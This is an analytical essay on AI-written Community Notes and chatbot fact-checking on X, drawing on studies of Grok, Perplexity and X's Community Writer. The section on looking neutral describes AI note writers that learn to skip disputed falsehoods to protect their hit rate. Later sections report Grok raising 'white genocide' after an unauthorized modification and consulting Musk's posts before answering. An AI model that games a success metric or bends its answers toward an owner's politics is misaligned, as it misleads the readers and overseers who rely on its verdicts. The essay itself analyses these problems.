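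Some operators give up this protection. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute publishes the alias of his AI writer, Kind Raspberry Chickadee, and shows every step it takes on a public page, *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*. DiResta has also written openly about building an AI writer. Both can expect some of the hostility that professional fact-checkers receive, but their openness gives them a chance to show that they are acting in good faith.

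Miller and colleagues mention no AI label in the box under the post, so ordinary readers probably don't know that AI wrote a note unless they open its detail page. The box has the usual line crediting readers, and someone scrolling past could reasonably assume that a person wrote the note. The evidence that people accept AI notes therefore comes from raters who knew what they were rating. Readers' apparent acceptance is weak evidence of how they would react to a note they knew AI had written.

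### Looking neutral by keeping quiet

The rules that make AI notes acceptable to both sides may also train AI writers to avoid the most disputed falsehoods. An AI writer that corrected only scams, fake images and miracle cures would offend neither party, but it would look neutral mainly because it wrote no notes on the subjects where people suspect correctors of taking sides.

The quota makes this a sensible strategy. Suppose a writer has 24 helpful notes, 4 not helpful and 72 undecided, which allows it 500 notes a day. It then adds 100 notes on disputed election claims, of which 4 are helpful, 4 not helpful and 92 deadlocked. It now has 28 helpful and 8 not helpful out of 200, a hit rate of 10 per cent, and its limit falls to 50 a day, even though it may have been right about every election claim. X can leave undecided notes that few people rated out of the calculation, but a deadlocked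 note usually has plenty of ratings.

The Community Writer's design also steers it away from disputed claims. The model that chooses posts learns from past posts, each marked by whether it ended up with a helpful note. A true post that needed no note and a false post over which raters deadlocked therefore get the same mark, and the model learns to pass over both. Even when the Community Writer submits a note on a disputed claim, the deletion step can remove it after the first few ratings if they split along party lines. Li and Bakker's writer was less exposed to this problem, because its posts were not chosen by a model trained on past verdicts. But it too declined 29 per cent of posts because people were unlikely to see them as misleading, and another 6.9 per cent for lack of evidence.

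The results by topic do not support the strongest version of this worry, that AI writers cannot satisfy both sides on divisive subjects. R Street found that 15.8 per cent of AI writers' political notes succeeded, compared with 5.7 per cent of human ones. On war and conflict, the figures were 13.2 and 7.1 per cent.

However, AI writers could also have a higher success rate on political posts because they choose the easier ones. R Street sorted notes into topics by keyword, so a note on a fake photograph of a senator and one on a claim that an election was stolen both count as political, though raters will agree about the photograph far more readily. AI writers' success rate on politics was 88 per cent of their overall rate, against 64 per cent for volunteers. On war, it was 73 per cent of their overall rate, against 80 per cent for volunteers. These results are too uneven to show that AI writers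 are generally good at handling disputed subjects.

R Street's preferred measure of quality also leaves out the notes that matter most here, those that raters deadlock over, because they never reach a verdict. It counts how many notes succeed among those that did, which is 88.8 per cent for AI writers and 68.5 per cent for volunteers. R Street calculates that 7,040 of the undecided AI notes had too few ratings, and attributes the rest, about 15,500 or half of all the AI notes in the study, to a filter that blocks notes with one-sided support. The 15,500 figure is probably too high, since Miller and colleagues found that 54 per cent of undecided notes from all writers had fewer than ten ratings, but deadlock is clearly common for AI notes too.

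The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI writers submitted notes on the Los Angeles screenshot, so they had not learned to avoid every disputed claim, but their notes failed as the volunteers' notes had. By the midterm elections that autumn, AI writers had been producing about half of the displayed notes for months, yet NewsGuard found that most of the false election claims it tracked had no visible note. Opposing raters still do not agree about elections, even with more and better-written notes.

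Operators who care about politics can still write about it and accept the penalty. Mahadevan's AI writer covers only American politics and elections and, according to its page, "will probably have a low 'helpfulness rating'". If its hit rate stays below 5 per cent, it will be confined to the Small feed, where the typical post is already ten hours old. It too declines most posts, usually because they are off its subject or because no fact-check matches the claim exactly. But it publishes its refusals, so anyone can check whether it passes over one party's falsehoods more often than the other's. X could ask every AI writer to do the same.

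Skipping disputed posts would save volunteers' limited time, and the failed notes on the Los Angeles claim used up many people's effort. But those notes also let DiResta show that the system had broken down. If every writer had predicted the deadlock and moved on, the public data would have contained no sign that anyone had tried to correct the claim.

A better test would start from a list of claims that professional fact-checkers had judged false and count how often AI writers and volunteers attempted a note on each, grouping the claims by how sharply the parties disagree about them. The evaluations so far start from the notes or from posts that an AI writer had chosen, so they can't count the false posts that a writer saw and left alone. If AI writers skip more of the divisive claims, X could exclude a note from the hit rate when most raters on one side support it and most on the other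 reject it. But partisans could then flood raters with slanted notes without reducing their quota.

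## Chatbots as fact-checkers, and who sees AI as neutral

On X, someone who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?" instead of writing a note and waiting for raters, and Grok will usually reply within seconds. Premise 4 is that AI can deliver corrections without a person bearing the social cost and without seeming partisan. Asking a chatbot probably does reduce the cost for the asker. People in both parties also accept corrections from an unnamed AI about as readily as from human fact-checkers, but they are divided over Grok, whose owner takes political sides.

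### Correction by proxy

Suppose the friend who saw the Los Angeles screenshot had asked Grok about it instead of explaining the count. If Grok had answered that Pratt did receive votes, the correction would have come from Grok, and the friend, having asserted nothing, could have claimed to be merely curious. This is correction by proxy, in which a person raises a doubt and a chatbot answers it.

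A proxy could spare the friend several losses. Nobody can accuse the friend of getting the facts wrong, because the friend stated none. Anyone who wants to argue can argue with Grok. If the friend also supports Pratt, other supporters may forgive a question more easily than a statement that their story is false. The friend doesn't need to understand vote counts or find a source, so a proxy helps people who keep quiet because they lack time or knowledge.

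But the friend's handle is still on the question, and the person who shared the screenshot will probably see it. Asking in public whether a post is true suggests that it might not be, and a verdict of "false" embarrasses the person who shared it in front of the same audience. British Facebook users in the survey by Gurgun and colleagues were less willing to challenge people they expected to embarrass, and asking through a chatbot doesn't remove that embarrassment. If the two are close friends, the sharer might resent the question more than a plain reply, since the asker consulted a machine in front of everyone instead of sending a private message.

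Some people also use the question to mock others. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, used a language model to classify 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. It marked 24.4 per cent as rhetorical or as containing no question. In a sample from the spring of 2025, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found that only 0.4 per cent of all messages to Grok amounted to harassment, but one of their examples is "Define woke for this idiot". The more often people tag Grok to mock someone, the more likely others are to read a sincere question as mockery.

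Someone who asks a chatbot also gives up control of the verdict. In the first hours of the Los Angeles rumour, according to DiResta, Grok called the supposed result anomalous, though it said the data might be incomplete. It had little to draw on except posts, which mostly repeated the rumour. It contradicted the claim only once corrections had appeared, so a friend who asked it that night might have strengthened the rumour. Some contributors submitted notes that argued only that Grok had said the post was correct. For the original viral post, X's Collaborative Notes tool first drafted a note confirming that one batch showed no votes for Pratt, because the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed.

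*Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) is the only study of how people treat users who correct others through a chatbot. It compared 50 replies that corrected a false claim in the user's own words with 50 that invoked Grok. The claims concerned stolen elections, vaccines, climate change, immigrants and crime, and supposedly staged mass shootings. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 direct corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of the 50 made through Grok had.

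Caramancion's sampling may have produced much of this difference, because it included only corrections that had received at least one reply. Someone who writes a correction gets a reply only if another user answers, and the users who answer are often angry. Someone who tags Grok normally gets a reply from Grok. If that reply counted, some of the 50 may have had no human reply, and so no chance of an insult. The requirement also helps to explain why the direct corrections fared so badly, since only about 14 per cent of the vaccine corrections in an earlier study of Twitter drew any direct reply.

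Even without this problem, 50 cases without an attack are consistent with a true rate as high as 6 per cent. Caramancion also grouped users who asked Grok a question with users who quoted its answer, although someone who quotes the answer has taken a side. Users who tag Grok may also be milder people or pick calmer threads. The study is a reason to test the idea properly, but it is not good evidence that the idea works.

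Correctors may also be safe because few people see the exchange. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's answers rarely reach anyone beyond the person who asked. That makes Grok less useful for warning the readers of a viral post, though not for settling a private doubt.

There seems to be no published experiment on how people judge a user who posts an AI-written correction or asks a chatbot for one. Researchers could show people the same false post with the same facts underneath, and vary whether another user writes the correction, pastes it from a chatbot or only asks a chatbot to check the post. They could then measure how much people like and trust that user and whether they suspect a political motive. People might see a user who asks a chatbot as fair-minded, lazy or cowardly.

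### Who asks, and how good the answers are

Many people use chatbots to check facts. According to Indicator's *Grok is this true*, researchers counted 447,083 posts that tagged Grok to check another post between March and September 2025. They estimated almost 1.4 million requests after including other ways of asking and requests to Perplexity, another chatbot that answers on X. These figures come from a working paper, and the total has changed with revisions. The February 2026 abstract of *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) gives 1.67 million English-language requests, or 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two chatbots. The version that Wack and Warren cite gives 1.56 million.

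Users who ask Grok for a fact-check are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. Supporters of both parties are more likely to question posts by Republicans. Both chatbots rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds have done in earlier research. The chatbot a user tags is therefore a better clue to their politics than the fact that they questioned a Republican's post.

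Renault and colleagues compared the chatbots' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time. The versions of Grok available to programmers did better than the one that answers on X, and chance could explain the remaining gap between them and the professionals. In the later version of the paper that Wack and Warren cite, three professionals rated 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a professional 57.9 per cent of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time.

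By that later measure, Grok agrees with a fact-checker almost as often as another fact-checker does. But the professionals disagree on two posts in five, probably because those posts are vague, exaggerated or partly true. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how Grok does on a plain falsehood such as the Los Angeles claim.

The chatbots also contradict each other. On posts both had rated, Grok and Perplexity agreed 52.6 per cent of the time, and on 13.6 per cent one rated the claim true and the other false. If a Republican tags Grok and a Democrat tags Perplexity under the same post, they may get opposite verdicts about one time in seven, which would leave their dispute unresolved, with a chatbot supporting each side.

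More recent tests suggest that chatbots' answers have become more consistent but remain uneven. Wack and Warren had Perplexity recheck a sample of Grok's verdicts from early 2026. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones. These figures leave out the posts that Grok rated as mixed, which makes them look better than the 2025 figure. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested chatbots on questions about the American elections and rated 66 per cent of Grok 4.3's answers accurate, specific and complete, compared with 89 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Full Fact, which since February 2026 has questioned chatbots about claims it is about to check, found that they wrongly placed images in Iran or Israel and accepted AI-generated political banners as real.

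Grok also gives readers little to check. Only 30.4 per cent of the answers in Wack and Warren's data named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 per cent gave a verdict with no evidence. Community notes are better on this point because X requires them to link to a source. A friend who relies on Grok may still have to find the evidence if someone in the thread asks for it.

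One advantage of the chatbot over notes is that it can tell people that a post is right. Of the 19,042 questioned posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4 per cent true. Community Notes never displays a note that supports a post, although contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study. Only 3.3 per cent of the questioned posts had a displayed note.

These confirmations could make Grok look fairer. Stein and Meyersohn found that readers distrust journalists more for correcting a claim than for confirming it, and a source that does both about equally is more likely to seem even-handed than one that only corrects. People seem to know that Grok does both. When Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok answers "true", the median answer was in the 45 to 54 per cent range.

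### The same correction under different labels

Researchers can test whether people see AI as neutral by showing them the same correction and changing only the credited source. In an early experiment by Yaqub and colleagues (2020), fact-checks credited to AI made Republicans more willing to share false stories, while those credited to professionals made them less willing. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT's own fact-checks and found that they did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, though human fact-checks did. These results may not hold today, because few people had used a chatbot in 2020 and the models of 2023 made more mistakes than current ones.

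Later results are more favorable. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 participants, who read fact-checks labeled as either human-written or AI-assisted. The fact-checks helped people tell true from false under both labels, even when they had no particular liking for AI. Republicans who knew that AI was involved sometimes thought the fact-check was less politically biased, though not consistently. This is the most direct support for premise 4 because the researchers measured perceived bias itself.

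In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann studied only Republicans. In September 2025, 1,450 of them scrolled through a simulated Facebook feed of posts that endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, twelve misleading and five true. Each post was randomly shown with no label or with a label that credited fact-checkers, other users or AI. Participants could react to, share or comment on the posts.

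Among the 1,209 people who engaged with at least one post, the engagement rate for misleading posts without a label was 57.5 per cent. The AI label lowered it by 2.3 percentage points, the label crediting other users by 2.1, and the fact-checkers' label by 1.0, which could be chance. When Hegemann reweighted the sample to resemble Republicans in general, the AI label kept its advantage over the fact-checkers' label, but the label crediting other users did not. The AI label and the label crediting other users did equally well.

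These effects are small. Republicans still engaged with more than half of the misleading posts, whichever label they saw. In a later article, *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann (2025) suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users, which would fit what Chae and Tewksbury found. But Hegemann measured how people engaged with the posts and did not ask what they thought of the source.

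University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) seems to point the other way. It describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain, who read true and false posts about subjects such as vaccines and taxes. People, mainly progressives, believed false news less when an AI had fact-checked it than when a human had. Conservatives reacted about the same to both, and relied more on the reputation of the news source. Jason Thatcher, one of the researchers, thinks conservatives trust humans because they are familiar and predictable.

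Hegemann found an advantage for AI among Republicans, while Thatcher's team found one mainly among progressives. The results may differ because of timing, since Thatcher's team used news from 2020 and 2022, or because one study measured engagement and the other belief. Thatcher's study, with 370 people across two countries, could also have missed a modest effect among conservatives. Premise 4 requires only that conservatives respond no worse to AI than to human fact-checkers, and this was true in both studies.

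*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that participants judging arguments, some of them fallacious, showed more trust under a human label than under an AI one. Crediting a human and then an AI kept most of that trust, but crediting the AI first did little better than crediting AI alone. That could matter for Collaborative Notes, where the AI comes first. By contrast, PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes an experiment with 1,601 Americans on policies such as importing medicines, in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not stop people from believing it. Neither experiment used corrections, but together they suggest that an AI label affects opinions of the author more than opinions of the subject.

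### When people know whose chatbot it is

Unlike an unnamed AI, a chatbot on X has a history, an owner and known politics. Renault and colleagues tested named chatbots in a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. The chatbots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew which chatbot had written the fact-check, their responses to Grok differed by party, but their responses to Perplexity did not. Republicans were probably more receptive to Grok, since far more Republicans than Democrats turn to it.

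This is the clearest evidence that people don't see AI as neutral simply because it is a machine. The correction in the Los Angeles thread would have come from "@grok", since the person asking has to tag the chatbot by name and the answer appears under that name. Correction by proxy on X therefore always discloses which chatbot gave the verdict, and some of what people think about Grok carries over to the friend who tags it.

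Other experiments made a chatbot's politics more obvious. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checkers from the same OpenAI model, GPT 5.1. They instructed one to reflect left-leaning views and let it search only left-leaning news sites, and did the reverse with the other. The 412 participants in the first experiment rated their trust in eight political headlines, checked four with each chatbot, then rated them again. The researchers never said which way a chatbot leaned, but they listed some of its sources, such as Mother Jones and MSNBC for the left one or Breitbart and Fox News for the right one. In a second experiment, 293 people chose which chatbot to use.

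Both chatbots lowered trust in false headlines and raised trust in true ones, even among people with opposing politics. The chatbot's politics mattered only when it confirmed a true headline that was unwelcome to the reader. People accepted such a headline less readily from a chatbot they thought was politically distant, but they gave up false headlines just as readily whichever chatbot checked them. They also changed their minds when the chatbot was wrong or could not reach a verdict, so mistakes by a trusted chatbot can do real harm.

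These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much the slant reduced the chatbots' persuasiveness. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) included a neutral comparison. In that study, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT for three rounds about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had first portrayed it as politically biased. The two results are compatible, because suspicion can weaken a correction without cancelling it. They also give politicians a reason to accuse chatbots of bias, since the accusation alone reduces a chatbot's influence.

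Ordinary Americans already suspect most chatbots of leaning left. In a study described in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how the models discussed contentious subjects. More people trusted the answers when researchers prompted the models to be more neutral. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by a collaborator of Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer on this subject, reports that people judged Grok's answers the most left-wing of any major model released by late summer 2025.

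That finding is hard to reconcile with the reputation that draws Republicans to Grok. People who read its answers without knowing they came from Grok may see one slant, while people who know that Elon Musk owns it may expect another. A verdict in a thread shows both the text and Grok's name, and different readers probably focus on different ones.

### X's own bots

Notes don't show readers the name of the AI that wrote them, and for most of 2026 X had not publicly identified the operators either. Indicator reported in May that eight accounts had produced half of the displayed notes, and described power over fact-checking as passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". The R Street Institute found that X had not documented who ran the AI accounts or which models they used.

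That changed in the autumn, when Miller and colleagues published their paper on X's Grok-based Community Writer. In October, DiResta (2026) and two Indicator journalists reported in the article *Briefing* that six accounts run by X had written more than 90 per cent of all AI notes in September, and 55 per cent of all notes, human or AI, that were rated helpful. The journalists' earlier picture of independent hobbyists had been mostly wrong. They pointed out that Community Notes began as a way to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, and that X had now taken much of that power back.

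Miller and colleagues defend X by arguing that the Community Writer is open, since anyone can read its code and find a list of the accounts it uses. They also argue that it has no special privileges, because it runs apart from X's internal systems and follows the same rules as every other AI writer. Their main argument is that human raters still decide which notes X displays.

Because the code is published, outsiders can now check which posts the software skips and why. But the decision about whether a claim is false comes from Grok, and the code around the model doesn't reveal what it learned in training.

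The claim of equal treatment is true of the rules but less so of the resources. DiResta and the two journalists calculate that X's accounts generated about 240,000 drafts in June and got about 3,600 helpful notes from them, a success rate of 1.5 per cent. An outside volunteer would have to pay to generate that many, but X does not. DiResta's AI writer can't search posts on X for evidence unless she pays for access or for Grok, while X's engineers can do so for free. X forbids developers to train a foundation or frontier model on its content, but it trained a special version of Grok on Community Notes data for its own writer. When X's writer and another bot both propose a note on the same post, X's comes first 90 per cent of the time. About 9 per cent of its notes succeed once deleted notes are counted, roughly the same as for the other leading bots, so its dominance comes more from volume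 and speed than from better notes.

Human raters are the strongest safeguard against bias. A note that favours Musk's side would have to satisfy raters who oppose that side, and raters have already stopped many bad AI-written notes. But raters judge only the notes they are shown, so if the Community Writer neglected one party's falsehoods, they would see nothing wrong, and volunteers would have to fill the gap.

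### A machine whose owner takes sides

Musk and his company have given people some reason to be suspicious of Grok. In 2025, AFP reported that xAI, Musk's company that makes the chatbot, had blamed an "unauthorized modification" for posts in which Grok raised "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked, a claim Musk had promoted. Musk also complained that Grok's sourcing was "terrible" and promised to overhaul it, according to Social Media Today. In July, the researcher Simon Willison found that Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). During the Los Angeles count, Musk replied to accounts spreading the false claim with "They're not even trying hard to hide the fraud anymore."

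Yet Grok did eventually contradict that claim, and in 2025 it rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'. The example from the section on partisan readings shows how observers might weigh this record. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that Grok favours Musk's political side. A biased Grok would have a 10 per cent chance of debunking a claim that helps that side, whether the claim was true or false. An honest Grok would behave like the honest correctors in that example. The believer again starts out thinking the claim 70 per cent likely to be true, and the doubter 30 per cent.

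| Chance that Grok favours Musk's side | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Before it answers | 30% | 30% |
| After it debunks the claim | 11% | 6% |
| After it lets the claim stand | 37% | 53% |

When Grok debunks a claim that helps its owner's side, both observers trust it more, just as they would trust a partisan who corrected their own side. If Grok lets the claim stand, it loses trust, mainly from the doubter, who has good reason to think the claim is false. So when Grok hedged for hours about the Los Angeles count, it could have looked loyal to Musk, although a lack of reliable reports explains the hedging just as well.

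Observers disagree about which side Grok might favour, although the table assumes they agree. A Pratt supporter who suspects that AI models lean left would take the same debunking as a sign that Grok favours the other side. If that suspicion also starts at 30 per cent, it rises to 53 per cent, as the believer's did in the original example. Grok can therefore lose trust on the right for contradicting Musk and on the left for hesitating to, and no single verdict can reassure both.

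Suspicion of one AI model also affects more corrections than suspicion of one person. Volunteers have different politics, so one volunteer's bias is weak evidence that another is biased. But a change to Grok could alter every answer it gives in a thread and every draft that the Community Writer bases on it. When people use the model to correct their friends, or a notes programme uses it to write notes, many corrections depend on one company's decisions. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told AFP that AI assistants can give biased answers after people change their instructions.

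This reasoning has mostly not affected readers of notes, because the line above each note credits other readers and doesn't mention Grok. In Wang and Feldman's experiment, corrections from Twitter itself were less persuasive, and a note drafted by X's own chatbot might be too if people knew its origin. X could test this by revealing who drafted a note to a random share of its readers, then publish how their reactions differed from those of other readers.

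## What volunteers stop doing when AI writes the notes

Premise 5 is that community correction loses nothing it depended on when AI does the writing. Volunteers still write notes and seem to propose almost as many as before AI writers arrived, but fewer of their notes reach the public. They also still do all the rating, which takes more time than the writing. AI-written corrections lack some of what a person adds besides the text, though part of that was already missing because notes are unsigned.

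### What a person adds besides the text

When the friend in the Los Angeles example replied to the screenshot with an explanation of the vote count, everyone in the thread could see that one ordinary user had taken the trouble to correct another. They also knew whom to blame if the correction was wrong.

Visible effort is some evidence that a corrector thinks the matter important. An AI draft takes its operator very little effort, so it gives readers no such evidence. People still put effort into AI notes by rating them. The R Street Institute estimates that a rating takes a minute and a half, and found that AI notes received about 304 ratings for each one that X displayed, including ratings of notes that were never displayed. That is about seven and a half hours of volunteers' time per displayed note, compared with nearly 23 hours for notes that people wrote. Readers see none of this work,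 but unsigned notes never showed them much of the author's effort either.

A correction also shows onlookers that correcting people is normal, which matters if some users keep quiet because they wrongly think others disapprove of it. Notes do this with a line saying that readers added context. On an AI-written note, that line is only partly true, because readers approved the note but didn't write it. People can still rate notes, which is the most common kind of participation. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* counts around 40,000 people who write a note in a typical month and about 605,000 who write or rate one. But anyone who learned that X's own software had drafted a note would have less reason to think that ordinary users correct each other.

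AI notes do worst on accountability for mistakes. A friend who gets something wrong can apologise in the same thread. Few people could trace a volunteer who writes under an alias, but the volunteer is still a person who might learn from the mistake. If raters reject eight of an AI writer's last ten notes on which they reached a verdict, X automatically cuts that writer to two notes a day. This limits further damage, but nobody has to explain the error to the people it misled.

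An AI draft gave the wrong date for the video of the No Kings protest, and a screenshot of the unfinished note spread the false claim. Sofia Rubinson, a NewsGuard editor, told Columbia Journalism Review that she could not remember this happening before. The raters could fairly say that they had never approved the note, and X could fairly say that it does not write outsiders' notes. Some operators do accept responsibility, as Mahadevan does by writing "I run it" on the public page for his AI writer. People also know which company to question about the Community Writer's notes. But X leaves the decision on each note to raters, who each contribute only a rating.

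### Volunteers who were already leaving

Volunteers had begun to lose interest before X allowed any AI writers. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reported that 67 per cent of people who wrote their first note in January 2024 wrote another within four months, compared with 54 per cent of those who started in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of notes that X displayed fell from 13.1 to 8.2 per cent.

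Alexios Mantzarlis, who wrote the article, and his co-researchers Zahra Arjmandi-Lari and Tom Stafford suspected that people give up when their notes never appear. To test this, they compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the 0.4 threshold for display with those whose first note scored just below it. Gao, Zhang and Rui used the same method to study deleted posts. Mantzarlis's team initially reported that having a first note displayed made people 5 per cent more likely to write again.

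The researchers have since repeated the analysis with data up to June 2026. About 69 per cent of newcomers just below the threshold wrote another note, and the researchers now estimate that having a first note displayed raises that share by 9.6 percentage points. But the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 24, so the comparison no longer shows that display makes a difference. One difficulty is that scores change over time, and the researchers had to adjust for the many notes that finished just below 0.4 but had been displayed earlier.

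Even if the 9.6 points are right, they explain little of the decline. X displays about one note in ten, so if it displayed none, the share of newcomers who return would fall by roughly 1 point (a tenth of 9.6), whereas it actually fell by 13.

Having their notes displayed may matter more to people who have been writing for a while, whom the comparison leaves out. In May 2025 notes briefly disappeared from X, and the number of contributors fell to 57 per cent of its usual level. Some people evidently write less when nobody outside the programme can see their notes, though those who kept contributing may not have noticed the disappearance. The programme also depends far more on experienced writers than on the average newcomer. In 2024 the most productive 1 per cent of authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes, so the programme would suffer more if AI discouraged a few hundred of them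 than if thousands of newcomers left after one attempt.

### Adding notes or replacing them

AI writers' share of displayed notes grew faster than expected. When Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* opened in February 2026, it showed a share of 22.9 per cent, averaged over a week, with peaks of 31 per cent. In Indicator's announcement, Mantzarlis predicted that the share would reach 50 per cent by December. The eight accounts that Indicator counted reached that level in May, and by September X's own accounts alone had reached 55 per cent, according to DiResta and two Indicator journalists.

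AI can write a larger share of notes without people writing fewer. R Street found that volunteers wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes each month from September 2025 to March 2026, while AI output rose from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. It concluded that AI was supplementing volunteers' work and did not appear to be displacing it. But AI never wrote more than about an eighth of a month's notes in that period.

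According to Miller and colleagues at X, the Community Writer submitted about 40,000 notes in four weeks of June 2026, 41 per cent of all those proposed. Everyone else must therefore have written about 58,000, or 62,000 over a full month at the same rate. Some of these came from outsiders' AI writers, so volunteers may have written a little less than in the winter, but they had clearly not stopped.

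However, their notes succeed less often. In the table, 100 represents the daily number of helpful notes just before AI writers joined. The total for September 2026 reflects the 86 per cent rise since then and is divided using the 55 per cent share. The results are approximate because the two percentages cover slightly different days.

| Helpful notes a day | Start of September 2025 | September 2026 |
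|---|---|---|
| X's own AI writers | 0 | 102 |
| Volunteers and outsiders' AI writers | 100 | 84 |
| Total | 100 | 186 |

Volunteers' successful notes have therefore fallen by at least a sixth, even though the total has nearly doubled. X is right that most of the growth is real, but if volunteers would have kept up their old rate without AI, AI writers replaced at least 16 of their notes for every 86 they added.

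AI writers may not have caused all of that fall. Volunteers' success rate was already declining. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* cites research by Zhou and Hou, who found that engagement with the programme dropped when X introduced Grok, which offers a quicker way to check a post. A general shortage of ratings is a less likely cause, because the Community Writer uses up relatively few. Perhaps AI writers now reach many of the posts on which raters agree easily, leaving volunteers with harder ones.

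X's main evidence that AI adds to human work is that 42 per cent of posts with a helpful note had none proposed by a volunteer. Miller and colleagues infer that volunteers saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write an alternative. But a volunteer who decides not to write because an AI note already exists has been crowded out, at least on that post. The figure comes from after AI began writing notes, so we can't tell from it whether volunteers would have written notes on those posts without AI.

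Suppose 100 posts have a helpful note, and 42 of them have only AI notes. If no volunteer would have written about those 42, AI has added 42 corrections and displaced nobody. If volunteers would have written successful notes on 30 of them, AI has added 12 corrections and replaced 30 successful volunteer notes. X's data would look the same in both cases.

X could tell the two apart by holding back AI notes from a random selection of posts for a day. If AI notes only add to what volunteers write, volunteers would write no more notes on those posts than on the others, and many would go uncorrected. If AI notes displace volunteers' notes, volunteers would write many of the missing ones. X could run this test easily, since in June it was already letting the Community Writer submit a second draft on a random tenth of posts. If X published the scores that the Community Writer uses to choose posts,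 outsiders could run a similar test by comparing posts just above its cut-off with posts just below, as Mantzarlis and his colleagues did with first notes.

Neither design would show what a displaced volunteer does next. Someone who finds a good AI note under one post may write a note on another, giving readers both, or may close the app. To find out, X would have to track people as well as posts, for example by hiding AI drafts from some contributors for a month and counting everything they wrote. R Street was confident that AI had displaced nobody, but it lists whether AI notes duplicate or complement human ones as a question for future work.

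What volunteers stop doing matters partly because they have used notes in ways nobody designed the programme for. Li and colleagues mention contributors who began using notes to flag spam and to credit the original creators of copied posts. Li and colleagues also worry that AI writers, which learn from past ratings, will settle on a single bland, inoffensive style and displace more expressive human writing.

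Coleman, who runs the programme, told Indicator that people clearly value AI notes, and that X built AI features after its most active contributors asked for them. So at least some of the contributors with the most reason to resent AI writers seem to want AI help.

### The work of judging

Volunteers spent more time rating notes than writing them even before AI wrote many notes. R Street assumes that checking a claim for a note takes between 20 minutes and two hours, so the 392,000 notes that people wrote during its seven-month study took between 130,000 and 785,000 hours. The 35.5 million ratings took about 890,000 hours at a minute and a half each. AI can take over all of the writing while leaving most of the rating to volunteers.

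Much of that second job is dull. Raters flagged AI notes as unnecessary about 277,000 times in those seven months, which R Street estimates took 6,900 hours of reading. Volunteers also seem to avoid judging difficult claims. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* cites a study by Wack, Warren and Alam, which found that notes on claims that take more effort to research and refute are less likely to get ratings. AI drafting could make this worse by giving raters many more easy notes to choose from.

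Raters get almost nothing in return. The one meaningful reward R Street identifies is the right to write notes, which people earn by rating well enough. That right loses some of its value when AI has usually written the note already. Miller and colleagues also see a reward in rating itself, because people enjoy helping a note appear, and a rating on one of the Community Writer's notes is more likely to do that. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether raters stay longer as a result.

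Recruitment has slowed a little. The number of people who had ever written or rated a note grew by about 350,000 during 2025, and by 128,000 in the first half of 2026. That count includes everyone who has left, so it doesn't measure how many raters remain.

Collaborative Notes take volunteers even more work, because X asks them to suggest changes as well as rate the notes. De and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the people rating these notes had already earned the right to write their own, and that they had given an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes. X has in effect turned some of its experienced writers into unpaid editors of Grok's drafts. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next, so that raters don't have to start again each time, and making it clearer that suggestions are optional.

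R Street recommends rewarding raters with badges, leaderboards, performance reports and perhaps free subscriptions to X. Reddit introduced payments for some of its volunteer moderators in 2023. R Street acknowledges that rewards with a cash value would tempt people to rate carelessly or in bulk. Aliases also limit the recognition a platform can give, because volunteers can't show their friends a badge without revealing which notes they wrote.

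Other proposals would save raters' time. Li and colleagues suggest reusing a human-approved note when the same claim appears elsewhere, or having two AI models argue for and against a note so that a rater only has to judge the argument. Laprevotte's rule for publishing by precedent would use existing human ratings to display more notes.

R Street would go further and let AI models rate notes too. Each model would learn from people in a different part of the political spectrum, and its ratings would count for less than a person's. This would ease the shortage, but Li and colleagues reserved rating for people because they thought readers' trust depended on it. If AI wrote the notes and supplied many of the ratings, the line crediting readers would apply to very little of the work.
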